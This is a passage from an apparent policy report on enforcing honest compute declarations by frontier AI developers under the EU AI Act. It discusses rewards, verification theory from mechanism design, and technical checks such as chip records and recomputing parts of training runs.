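Critics can also object that these rewards weaken the checks that keep developers honest. If lighter supervision cut the chance of detection from 20 to 10 per cent, the fine needed to deter lying would rise from €40 million to €90 million. If following the code also took a quarter off a €40 million fine, the regulator would have to catch 25 per cent of liars instead of 20.

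The European Commission expects to ask developers that don't follow the code for more information because it knows less about how they comply. A developer that follows the code may have answered the same questions already. That justifies sending it fewer requests about matters it has documented well, but not reducing checks for undeclared training runs, which a developer can hide while following the rest of the code. The regulator could keep those checks at the same level for everyone and reduce only the paperwork.

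### Protection from lawsuits

Protection from lawsuits can outweigh the burden of a developer's duties, and lawmakers have already proposed offering it in exchange for information. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for errors by AI products that professionals such as doctors use. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill requires a public "model card" that describes, among other things, the sources of the training data and the product's limitations. VentureBeat called this "transparency as the price of limited liability" and expected industry lobbyists to press for wider rights to redact information.

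An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further by protecting developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. It covers disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026.

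Immunity has an advantage over most other rewards because the developer needs it only when somebody sues. If the developer would lose its immunity over a false statement in the model card, the person suing has a strong reason to look for one, and a court may order the developer to hand over its records. The check then comes before the settlement, as in Greco and Scarcello's scheme, and the regulator doesn't have to find every lie itself. However, losing immunity because of a false statement is still a punishment by the strict definition.

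But immunity is worth most to the developers of the most dangerous AI models. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of facing a €1 billion judgment and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. On average, immunity saves the careful developer €1 million and the careless one €20 million. In the incentive model, a developer reports honestly only if lying would lose it a reward of at least €8 million, so the careful developer would still gain by lying. The careless one would receive far more than it needed to report honestly, and would also lose much of its financial reason to make its AI model safer.

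LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a response to a state policy report, argues that liability grows automatically with risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best how to reduce the risk cheaply. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, but not at the expense of third parties. For example, a hospital could agree to take on some of the risk in exchange for detailed information about a model, and its patients could still sue.

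A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) leaves much less room for such bargains. It would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also ban liability waivers and cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release.

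In Washington, politicians from both parties opposed immunity for AI developers in the autumn of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold developers liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, his message to the companies was "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A bill by Representative Lori Trahan, reported in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

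Supporters of an exchange can answer that a right to sue is of little use to people who can't find out how a model was made. They can also limit the protection to minor errors. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the safeguard when other rules fail, and a limited exchange would leave that liability in place. But narrower immunity would reward developers less, and might no longer be enough to offset the burden of the duties.

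Some legal benefits can't reward honesty because every developer gets them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Developers might support the bill because of that pause, but once it passed, a developer that lied would benefit from the pause as much as an honest one.

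### Government contracts and computing power

Governments can also use their purchasing to reward honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they require independent audits of the AI companies they buy from, with stricter rules for fields such as health and defence. It presents this as a middle way between regulating the whole industry and doing nothing, but accepts that procurement rules alone are unlikely to deal fully with the risks.

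For a developer that makes a 20 per cent profit on its sales, a €40 million contract is worth €8 million, which is just enough to deter lying in the example if the government withholds the contract from liars. But the government has to audit every bidder's compute. If it exempts developers below the threshold, a developer can falsely claim to be below it and still win the contract. Auditing every bidder will catch such a developer as long as the auditors can find undeclared runs. The contract then works mainly by persuading developers to accept a check, so it has no effect on developers that don't want to sell to the government.

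*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests another possibility, that governments let companies accumulate very large amounts of compute only if they comply with the rules. A developer that needs more chips to train its next model would have a lot to lose. Strictly speaking, withholding compute is again a punishment, and a harsh one if the mismatch was an honest mistake.

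A government could instead offer honest developers free time on public computers, but that would partly defeat the purpose of the threshold by encouraging the activity the regulator wants to supervise. At €2 per chip-hour, €10 million buys five million hours. On the chips in the earlier example, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or most of the compute needed to train another model at the EU's threshold. The regulator could avoid this by restricting the free time to safety research, though the time would then be worth less to many developers.

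### Paying developers to obey the law

Many people will object to any of these rewards on principle. Developers already have a legal duty to tell the truth, and the public doesn't usually pay companies for obeying the law. The money would also go to developers that would have been honest anyway. And once a reward exists, a developer may treat honesty as a service it can stop providing when the payments end.

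One reply is that the reward buys information the regulator can't reliably get any other way. If it could detect false declarations often enough, or impose a large enough fine, it wouldn't need to pay. In the example, the regulator no longer needs a reward it can withhold once the fine reaches €40 million. The objection is therefore weakest where the law forbids large fines or where regulators can't tell mistakes from lies.

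Rewards could also favour large companies, which have the staff to win government contracts and the lawyers to claim immunity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* responds to a related worry, the burden of regulation, by arguing that only a few companies can train frontier models and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. But the paper dates from 2025, and by April 2026 Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, so the companies affected may no longer be so few or so rich.

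A regulator could respond by offering rewards only to companies that its fines can't deter. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine reaches €40 million at a turnover of about €1.3 billion. In the example, companies above that size would need no reward if the Commission were willing to impose the maximum. A company whose maximum fine is €15 million would need the €5 million reward calculated above.

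## Checking only some declarations

A verifier can save money by not checking declarations that nobody has a reason to falsify. A lender, for example, doesn't need to investigate a borrower who repays in full. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, used the cost of checking facts that only one party knows to explain why people often choose simple debts over contracts that adjust to every circumstance.

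Suppose a shopkeeper owes €100,000 at the end of the year, and only she knows what she has earned. If she pays in full, the lender doesn't inspect her books. If she says she can't, the lender inspects them and takes what she has, up to €100,000. A shopkeeper who has €150,000 and claims to have €60,000 therefore still pays €100,000. The lender must charge the same amount for every declaration it doesn't check, because if it accepted either €100,000 or €90,000 without an inspection, a shopkeeper who could pay €100,000 would pay €90,000.

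Correction is enough here because the lender inspects every claim of hardship. Later theorists let the verifier check claims at random. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes how Border and Sobel, in 1987, chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people understating their wealth. When some claims go unchecked, correction alone no longer removes the gain from lying, as in the threshold model. Most rules in this section therefore take a benefit away from anyone caught lying, sometimes even one they would have earned by telling the truth. Because these rules withhold rewards, they are not strictly "no punishment" rules, even when they involve no fines.

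### The favoured claimant

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, asked how to give a prize to one of several claimants without using payments. In one of their examples, a government chooses a town for a new hospital. Each town wants the hospital and knows better than the government how much people would use it. The government can find out by paying for a study.

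The best rule works as follows.

1. The government picks one town to favour and sets a threshold.
2. Every town declares its value, and the government subtracts the cost of studying that town.
3. If every other town is below the threshold, the favoured town gets the hospital and the government studies nobody.
4. Otherwise, the government studies the town with the highest figure, which may be the favoured one. That town gets the hospital if the study confirms its declaration. If not, the hospital goes to another town.

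Suppose there are three towns, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and a study costs 8. The best threshold is then 32 after subtracting the cost of the study, so a town that isn't favoured has to declare more than 40 to be considered. At exactly 40, the government is indifferent between giving the hospital to the favoured town without a study, which is worth 50 on average, and studying the better candidate, which is worth 58 on average minus the 8 for the study. In 16 per cent of cases, both other towns fall below 40 and the government pays for no study. Otherwise it pays for one.

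A town that isn't favoured can win only after a study, so exaggerating can't help it. The favoured town gets the hospital without a study only when all the other towns are below the threshold, which its own declaration can't affect. Otherwise, it also has to pass a study to win.

The rule still punishes a town for a false claim. For example, a town worth 80 that claims 90 loses the hospital when the study finds the mismatch, even if 80 would have been enough to win.

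Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that a claimant that costs more to check is more likely to be favoured. In the example, raising one town's study cost from 8 to 18 would raise its threshold from 32 to 42 and make it the favoured town. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat these costs as fixed, but a regulator that applied the same rule to AI developers would give them a reason to keep records that are hard to inspect.

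### When the check comes after the award

If the government discovers the truth only after building the hospital, it can't take back everything the town gained. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models this problem. The verifier always learns the truth about the winner for free, but only after awarding the prize, and can then take back only a fraction of it, as when a college cancels the rest of a scholarship.

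Simply choosing the applicant with the highest claim fails, because everyone makes the highest possible claim and the choice becomes a lottery. Let *c* be the fraction that the college can take back. A weak applicant who lies gets a strong applicant's chance of winning, but keeps only 1 − *c* of the prize. To keep weak applicants honest, the college must therefore ensure that

chance of the weakest ≥ (1 − *c*) × chance of the strongest.

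If it can recover 60 per cent of a scholarship, the weakest applicant needs at least 40 per cent of the strongest applicant's chance.

With few applicants, the best way to do this is to accept claims only within a range, say from 30 to 80, and choose the applicant with the highest claim. Applicants worth 95 and 85 both claim 80, and the college picks between them at random. With many applicants, the college should shortlist everyone above a single threshold and some of those below it, then draw a winner from the shortlist.

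*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) combines limited penalties with costly checks. Li found that the best rule again depends on the number of applicants. When there are few, the rule distorts the choice only among weak applicants, much as in the hospital example. When there are many, a weak applicant has little chance of winning honestly and so has more to gain from exaggerating. The principal must then also reduce the advantage of a very high claim.

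Unlike a scholarship, an exemption from AI rules can go to one developer without depriving another, but a late check causes the same difficulty. In the earlier example, a developer caught after six months had already saved €2.5 million. Unless the regulator charges the developer for those months, it would have to give honest developers above the threshold the same amount of relief to remove the incentive to lie.

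### Checking larger claims more often

For the self-marked home exams in the first section, Meir and colleagues found the best compromise between retesting everyone, retesting nobody and threatening enormous penalties. Their result assumes that retests are perfectly accurate.

Marks run from 0 to 1. The teacher chooses a guaranteed mark γ, and the most a student can be left with below zero is ξ. A student who reports γ or less gets γ without a retest. The teacher retests a student who reports a higher mark *t* with probability

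q(*t*) = (*t* − γ)/(*t* + ξ).

Students who pass the retest, and those the teacher doesn't retest, get the mark they reported. Those whose retest shows their report was wrong get −ξ. If ξ is zero, they only lose their marks, which is the case of limited liability.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy takes two lines:

- A false report of γ or less brings γ, and a higher false report *r* brings on average (1 − q)*r* − qξ = *r* − q(*r* + ξ) = *r* − (*r* − γ) = γ.
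- An honest report brings the student's true mark or γ, whichever is higher, which is never less than γ.

With γ = 0.5, the chances of a retest are as follows.

| Reported mark | Chance of a retest if ξ = 0 | Chance of a retest if ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% |

A student who falsely reports 0.8 under limited liability therefore has a 62.5 per cent chance of getting 0.8 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 0.5. If true marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests a fraction 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 2 of students, or about 15.3 per cent. The larger penalty reduces this to 6.8 per cent. In both cases students get on average 0.125 more than they deserve, because everyone below 0.5 is raised to 0.5.

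The teacher can reduce this overpayment only by retesting more students. With γ = 0.2 and no extra penalty, the teacher must retest 48 per cent of the class to reduce it to 0.02.

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their requirements can do better. If γ is the most that a liar can expect from such a rule, every honest student must get at least γ, or some would lie. The overpayment is therefore at least as large as under their own rule. An honest student who isn't retested must also get at least the mark he or she reported. The rule must therefore retest a report of *t* with a probability of at least (*t* − γ)/(*t* + ξ), or a liar who reports *t* could expect more than γ.

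So if some students deserve nothing, a teacher who can only withhold marks must either retest everyone or give someone more marks than they deserve. This problem disappears if everyone deserves something. Meir and colleagues give the example of US income tax in 2013, when even people in the highest bracket kept about 60 per cent of their income. The tax office could guarantee everyone 60 per cent at no cost, and would need to audit only 30 per cent of people. But anyone it caught cheating would lose all their income, so "limited" liability can still be severe.

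The teacher doesn't need to know in advance how marks are distributed. She can set each student's guaranteed mark from the other students' reports, so that nobody can influence their own. This requires no extra retests and raises the average excess of awarded marks over deserved marks by at most 1/*n* in a class of *n* students.

### Why correction would not be enough

The rule would fail if the teacher only corrected wrong reports. If a student deserves 0.7 and reports 0.8, with γ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, correction would give the student 0.8 with probability 0.625 and 0.7 otherwise. That averages about 0.76, more than the 0.7 from an honest report. Under the actual rule, a student caught misreporting gets 0 instead of 0.7, which lowers the average to 0.5.

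This punishment is harsher than it has to be, because the teacher needs to withhold marks only from students who claim too much. The rule also gives nothing to a student who deserves 0.8 but reports 0.7. The teacher could safely give that student 0.8 after a retest, because the student would still do better by reporting 0.8.

Weak students also have only just enough incentive to be honest. A student who deserves 0.3 gets 0.5 by being honest and 0.5 on average by claiming 0.8, so one who enjoys a gamble might lie. Raising the retest rate from 37.5 to 40 per cent would fix this for most people, because a false claim of 0.8 would then bring only 0.48 on average.

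### Checks that make mistakes

If a retest can give the wrong result, an honest student may lose everything through bad luck. Meir and colleagues address this with proper scoring rules, formulas that give people the highest expected score when they report their true average. One is 2*sx* − *x*², where *x* is the report and *s* is the measured result. If the student's true average is *t*, the expected score is *t*² − (*x* − *t*)², which is highest when *x* equals *t*.

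The teacher can't just apply this formula to a few students and accept everyone else's reports, because that wouldn't be truthful. In the simplest version that works, she retests each student with a probability equal to the reported mark. A student who isn't retested gets the reported mark plus 0.25, and one who is gets twice the measured mark minus 0.75. On average, these add up to

0.25 + *t*² − (*x* − *t*)².

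A student who deserves 0.8 expects 0.89 for saying so and 0.85 for claiming to be perfect.

This rule comes closer to "no punishment" than the other random checks in this section, because the mark after a retest depends only on the measured result, not on the student's report. Honesty is the best strategy because a higher claim makes a retest more likely, and even honest students get lower marks on average when retested. The student who deserves 0.8 gets 1.05 without a retest but averages 0.85 with one. The rule still doesn't meet the strict definition, because it marks students who aren't retested on their unverified reports.

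If retests are noisy and true marks are evenly spread, the teacher has to retest half the class and gives marks that are 0.083 too high on average. With perfect retests, she would need to retest only about 11 per cent of the class to get the same average excess and the same largest possible loss of 0.75. Noise also means that an honest student who does badly on the retest can end up below zero. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if the teacher can only withhold marks and retests are noisy, nothing works better than a lottery between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

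The random checks in *Mechanism Design* can miss a lie but never produce a false accusation. If every possible lie has at least some minimum chance of detection, a planner can make any decision rule truthful without fines by offering a large enough payment and withholding it from liars who are caught. However, the payment may have to be very large, because a liar keeps the decision that the lie produced and loses the payment only if caught. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, keeping a developer honest about €10 million of duties would take a payment of €50 million, or €40 million if the developer also lost its exemption when caught. The threshold model needed a reward of only €8 million because the regulator paid it only to developers it had verified as above the threshold, so a liar did not receive it even when nobody checked.

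The result also depends on catching small lies. Suppose a verifier catches every large lie but never a small one. *Mechanism Design* shows that, for a broad class of problems, such a verifier can make no more decision rules truthful than one who checks nothing. Because the verifier misses small lies, the rule itself must remove any gain from them. A large lie is equivalent to a chain of small ones, so this also removes the gain from large lies.

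Larger fines allow fewer checks here too. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) proves that, with large enough fines, the expected number of people to check need not grow with the number who make declarations. It also solves the reverse problem of finding the smallest fines that keep people honest, given the chances of detection.

### Choosing the right test

In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) let the verifier choose a test after hearing the claim. If a developer claims to have trained a small model, for example, a regulator could ask for its chip records or interview its engineers. Suppose the chance of passing the records test is 90 per cent for honest developers and 30 per cent for liars, while the chance of passing the interview is 80 per cent for honest developers and 60 per cent for liars.

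The records test is better than the interview. If the regulator randomly failed one in nine of the developers who passed it, honest developers would pass 80 per cent of the time, as they do in the interview, but liars would pass only 27 per cent. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a verifier with the better of two such tests can achieve anything that the weaker one allows.

They also assume that people can fail a test on purpose without the verifier being able to tell. A regulator therefore can't safely reward failure. If a low score on a capability test earns an exemption, the developer of a highly capable model can make it score badly. The EU runs this risk when it lets developers use benchmark results to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk. An exemption should instead depend on a check that only an honest developer is likely to pass, such as whether its chip records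 are complete.

### Reversing the default for AI developers

Under the EU's rules, a developer that doesn't report a model avoids the extra duties unless the Commission finds out. The regulator could instead treat every developer as above the compute threshold by default. Developers would then have to declare that they are below it to avoid the duties, and the regulator would know to check those declarations.

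Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, provide the closest theory. A decision-maker must say yes or no to someone who always wants a yes, and has some free but imperfect evidence about the person. The best rule is to say yes without a check if the evidence is favourable enough, and otherwise to say no but let the person appeal. The decision-maker checks every appeal and grants those that are strong enough to justify both a yes and the cost of the check.

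For AI developers, the free evidence could be the number of chips that a company has bought or rented. A company with far too few to reach the threshold would get its exemption automatically, so thousands of small developers would not have to prove that they are small. The models in this section mostly assume that being checked costs an honest person nothing, which is unlikely to be true of an audit of computing records. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* addresses the related problem of dividing a bankrupt estate among creditors who have to spend money to support their claims.

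The regulator could also publish its cutoff. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle show that the decision-maker gains nothing by keeping the evidence secret, and illustrate this with the example of a court. Half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence is right two-thirds of the time. The judge wants to acquit all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. If defendants know the evidence and the judge acquits half of the guilty whatever it shows, one case in four needs a trial. Secrecy reduces this to one in eight, because guilty defendants expect the evidence to be against them, so the judge can concentrate trials on cases where it is. But she can hold equally few trials without secrecy if she acquits fewer guilty defendants when the evidence is against them and more when it isn't.

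This assumes that the evidence matters only for what it reveals and that the person can't change it. But a developer that knew the cutoff might rent its chips through several subsidiaries.

If checking every appeal costs too much, the regulator could use the rule for home exams, with relief from duties in place of marks. Suppose the full duties cost €10 million and the regulator lets every developer skip €2 million of them without a check, so that γ = 0.2. A developer caught claiming too much relief must carry out all the duties and pay any fine.

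| Relief claimed | Chance of a check with no fine | With a €10 million fine | With a €15 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €5 million | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| €8 million | 75% | 33% | 26% |
| €10 million | 80% | 40% | 32% |

In every case, a developer that deserves no relief expects to gain €2 million whether it lies or reports honestly. The drawback is that developers of the largest models skip a fifth of their duties. The regulator could let them skip the duties that matter least for safety, or it could enforce every duty and pay each developer €2 million instead.

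If the regulator gives no free relief and imposes no fine, it has to check every claim. With a €15 million fine, it has to check 40 per cent of claims for full exemption, the same share as in the threshold model. Reversing the default therefore doesn't make each false claim easier to deter, but it helps because the regulator can choose which claims to check from a list instead of searching for developers that have said nothing.

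*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who sets a separate audit probability for each kind of report, and considers the effect of limiting the number of audits. In the table, ten claims for full relief require eight checks on average if there is no fine. A regulator that can afford only four would have to introduce a €10 million fine or raise the free relief from €2 million to €6 million. Its choice will depend on the price of technical checks.

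### Few developers

The rule for home exams is truthful even with a single student, so having few developers doesn't directly undermine it. But it does make γ harder for the regulator to choose. If the regulator learns about the industry from other developers' reports, the possible extra overpayment of 1/*n* of the full duties is €2 million per developer in the example with five developers, and about €330,000 with 30. Five developers could also agree on what to report, since each one's report affects the others' relief.

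Another of Meir and colleagues' ideas would be more plausible with a large group. If the teacher knows exactly how many students deserve each mark, she can count the reports and retest only when too many students claim the same mark. Everyone is then honest in equilibrium, and she never has to retest anybody. Meir and colleagues concede that a teacher is unlikely to know this exactly. A regulator is even less likely to know how many models there are at each level of compute.

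The regulator must also keep its promise to check. If the rule works, developers report honestly, so every check confirms their claims. A regulator short of money will be tempted to skip the checks, and a handful of developers that deal with it regularly would soon notice. It could make the promise more credible by choosing which claims to check in a public lottery and paying an outside auditor in advance.

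### Repeated claims

Developers can claim relief for each new model they release, but letting them retry rejected claims can weaken the rule. Suppose the regulator checks half of all claims for full relief and imposes no fine. A developer that can resubmit a rejected false claim has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting it past the regulator within three attempts. Any developer caught once should therefore have to wait before claiming again, or be checked for certain next time.

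Repetition can also help, because a developer that expects to make future claims has something to lose. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who gives the same resource to one of several people each round. The planner can audit the winner only after the award and can neither take the resource back nor impose a fine, so the planner punishes liars by reducing their chances in later rounds.

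Dai and colleagues prove that the number of audits grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 roughly doubles the limit. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong person has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Dai and colleagues also extend the method to audits that contain errors or that people can partly distort. The guarantee may mean little for AI developers, though, because the limit on audits also grows with the cube of the number of participants. For ten developers that cube is 1,000, and they may not release that many models between them in years.

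How often to check may also depend on how much time remains. Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, consider a chief executive who wants to buy a company regardless of its quality and a board that wants to buy only a good one. The board can pay to check each proposal, and can refuse all further proposals after catching a lie. If checks are cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should start by checking often and gradually check less. It can check less because it will accept any proposal at a final deadline, so an executive caught lying has more to lose as the deadline approaches.

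The pattern can reverse when there is little time and the board would rather buy nothing than a bad company. The executive then has less and less to look forward to, and the board has to check more often, with certainty in the last period. Li and Libgober found that the main result also holds, with different probabilities, when the board can't fully commit to its plan. The executive in their model needs only one approval, whereas AI developers need relief repeatedly. Even so, a regulator should probably watch a developer more closely when it is about to leave the market, because the threat of refusing it future relief would then do little to deter it.

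### Developers that never come forward

In all of these models, people can get what they want only by asking for it. The town can't build the hospital itself, and the student can't award the mark. But a developer that secretly trains an AI model already has any relief it could have asked for, so the regulator has no claim to check and no reward to withhold.

A reversed default legally applies to a hidden developer, but has no practical effect until somebody finds the developer. The regulator could therefore make developers prove their status to businesses they can't avoid dealing with. Cloud companies might rent large clusters only to developers with a certificate showing that they carry out the duties or are exempt. Business customers might have to ask for the same certificate before buying access to a model. A hidden developer would then lose chips or sales, and many would find it cheaper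 to declare.

This would work less well for a developer that owns its chips and uses the model only inside the company, because it needs neither a cloud provider nor customers. The regulator would have to find the training run itself.

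## Compute declarations: which false reports can be detected, and at what cost

How hard it is to find a hidden training run depends on which false declarations a developer could make undetected. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) defines, for each true state of affairs, the set of declarations a person could make undetected. This set contains every possible declaration if nobody checks anything, only the truth under full verification, and something in between under partial verification.

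### Three levels of compute

Suppose a regulator sorts models into large, medium and small by training compute, and wants to impose duties only on the large ones. Every developer would rather have no duties. The regulator's checks detect every overstatement and any large model declared as small, but they miss models declared one level too low.

| True level | Can pass as | If the regulator exempts "medium" and "small" | If the regulator exempts only "small" |
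|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large or medium | Declares medium and escapes its duties | Has duties |
| Medium | Medium or small | Declares medium, no duties | Declares small, no duties |
| Small | Small | Declares small, no duties | Declares small, no duties |

If the regulator exempts everyone who declares a medium or small model, developers of large models will declare medium ones. No rule that relies on honest declarations can prevent this, because it would have to exempt developers who truthfully declare medium models, and developers of large models can make the same declaration.

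The regulator can still get the result it wants by exempting only developers who declare a small model. Developers of large models can't declare a small one without being detected, so they take on the duties. Developers of medium models are exempt, as the regulator wants, but only because they falsely declare small models and the checks don't detect this. The example follows one by Green and Laffont that Strausz (2017) describes in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*.

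Such cases are awkward for theorists because they usually rely on the revelation principle, which says that a truthful rule can achieve whatever any other rule can. Green and Laffont showed that the principle still holds with partial verification under a nested-range condition, which requires that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. The example violates this condition because large can pass as medium and medium as small, but large can't pass as small.

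The condition would hold again if the regulator could also tell large models from medium ones, and honest declarations would then be enough. It would also hold if the check were worse and large models could pass as small, but then no rule of any kind could impose duties on large models alone.

When the principle fails, finding the best rule can be very hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and all participants want the same thing, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A regulator can solve the three-level example by hand, but perhaps not a scheme with dozens of levels and kinds of evidence.

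Strausz's remedy is to separate claims from the evidence required to support them. The developer of a medium model reports its size honestly, and the regulator then asks for evidence that the developer of a small model could produce but the developer of a large one could not. Ball and Kattwinkel use the same example to argue that the verifier should choose the test to suit the decision. A regulator that wants to exempt everything below 10²⁶ FLOP should ask a developer that declares 5 × 10²⁵ for records that nobody above 10²⁶ could supply, rather than only checking whether the declared figure is plausible.

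Ball and Kattwinkel also extend the nested-range condition to checks that work only some of the time. If honest developers always pass, the condition requires a large model's chance of passing as small to be at least its chance of passing as medium multiplied by a medium model's chance of passing as small. If both chances are one half, the large model must pass as small at least a quarter of the time. Real checks on compute will often violate this condition, because a hundredfold understatement is much easier to spot than a small one.

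### Lies that need no check

In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) consider rules under which payments could make people report truthfully, and ask how much checking would make them truthful without payments. They call a false report harmless if the person could never gain by making it, and a verifier can ignore such reports.

With a single threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, most false reports are harmless. Developers below the threshold already have the result they want. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ gains nothing by declaring 6 × 10²⁵ or 1.5 × 10²⁵. The regulator only has to detect figures below the threshold from developers above it. If it always did so in time, correction alone would remove the gain from lying. (Ceppi and colleagues also allow the verifier to penalise liars, for instance by excluding them from the market, so their own results don't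 depend on correction.)

The analysis also explains why a verifier that catches only large lies tends to achieve little, as in the previous section. A method that catches every error above 30 per cent won't stop a developer with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from declaring 9.9 × 10²⁴, an understatement of 10 per cent. A check that catches all understatements and no overstatements would be far more useful.

Unfortunately, documents tend to be better at preventing developers from overstating their compute than from understating it, and few developers near a threshold would be tempted to overstate. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) considers evidence that people can hide but not fabricate. Chip records are often like this, since leaving out an invoice is easier than forging one from a cloud company.

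Checks can't always replace payments. Ceppi and colleagues discuss an auction of business licences in which the government can check that the winner has enough stock, so that nobody can overbid. This check can replace payments if each company wants one particular group of cities, but not if a company would accept either of two groups. Say a company values licences for the first group at 10 and the second at 8, and the prices would be 5 and 1. If it had to pay, it would choose the second group, which leaves it with 7 instead of 5. Without payments, it prefers the first group. It can get that group without overstating either value by declaring values of 7 and 2, which leave 2 and 1 after the prices. If the rules may also use lotteries over three or more outcomes, hardly any false report is harmless under all the possible rules.

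### Declared and undeclared compute

The first section distinguished checking a declared figure from finding undeclared runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared work happened as described
- confirm that it met the rules, for example by testing the resulting model
- confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work
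- confirm that there are no large data centres that nobody has declared.

Baker and colleagues consider treaties between rival states, and they use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for months. The same tasks are easier for a national regulator, because a company usually can't call on a state's intelligence services to help it deceive the regulator.

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so the weakest check roughly determines the chance of detection. The developer could also split a violation between a known data centre and a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for violations half as large in each place, which would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the EU's threshold.

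### Chip and cloud records

The simplest check estimates compute from the number of chips, their type and the hours they ran. For example, Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed take about 6.9 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so if the developer rented its chips, the regulator can get the chip-hours from the cloud company's bills instead of relying on the developer.

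As with honest estimates, the main source of error is the share of peak speed that chips reach. Baker and colleagues report that this share can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, although large training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent. Records can therefore rule out a tenfold understatement, but they cannot settle a case near the threshold.

Digital signatures can make it harder to change records later. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record that includes the type of chip, the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and a fingerprint of the finished model. A buyer or regulator can confirm that the record belongs to that exact model. It doesn't include the number of chips, so the regulator would have to find that in the logs. A signature also can't show that a log was complete or correct when the developer signed it.

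Most of these records already exist, and the main expense is the staff time needed to read them. They are the obvious place for a regulator to start in 2026.

### Recomputing parts of a run

A verifier can also repeat some of the training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) built a monitoring scheme around an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved along the way. The verifier picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later copy.

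Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. It also might not give a clear answer, because two honest runs from different random starting points produce different, equally valid weights (*SciCheck*, 2026). But repeating only a few steps from a known starting point, with known data in a known order, should give the same result apart from tiny rounding differences.

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

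1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so checking a huge run need not take more samples than checking a small one. But if only one record in 100,000 is false, 3,200 checks give about a 3 per cent chance of finding one.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every part of the transcript. These can check, for instance, that the weights don't jump abruptly and that the model has memorized its most recent training data best. The verifier can also require random initial weights and a random data order. Researchers have done only limited tests of these methods, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

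In a newer test of the method, *Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repetition of training steps. This added very little to the trainer's work on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using two common ways of spreading training across chips. By issuing more challenges, the verifier can raise the chance that a bad run fails the check as high as it wants.

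These training runs were real but small. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Even at full scale, recomputation could confirm only the steps in the transcript, so it couldn't reveal a second run that the developer never logged.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

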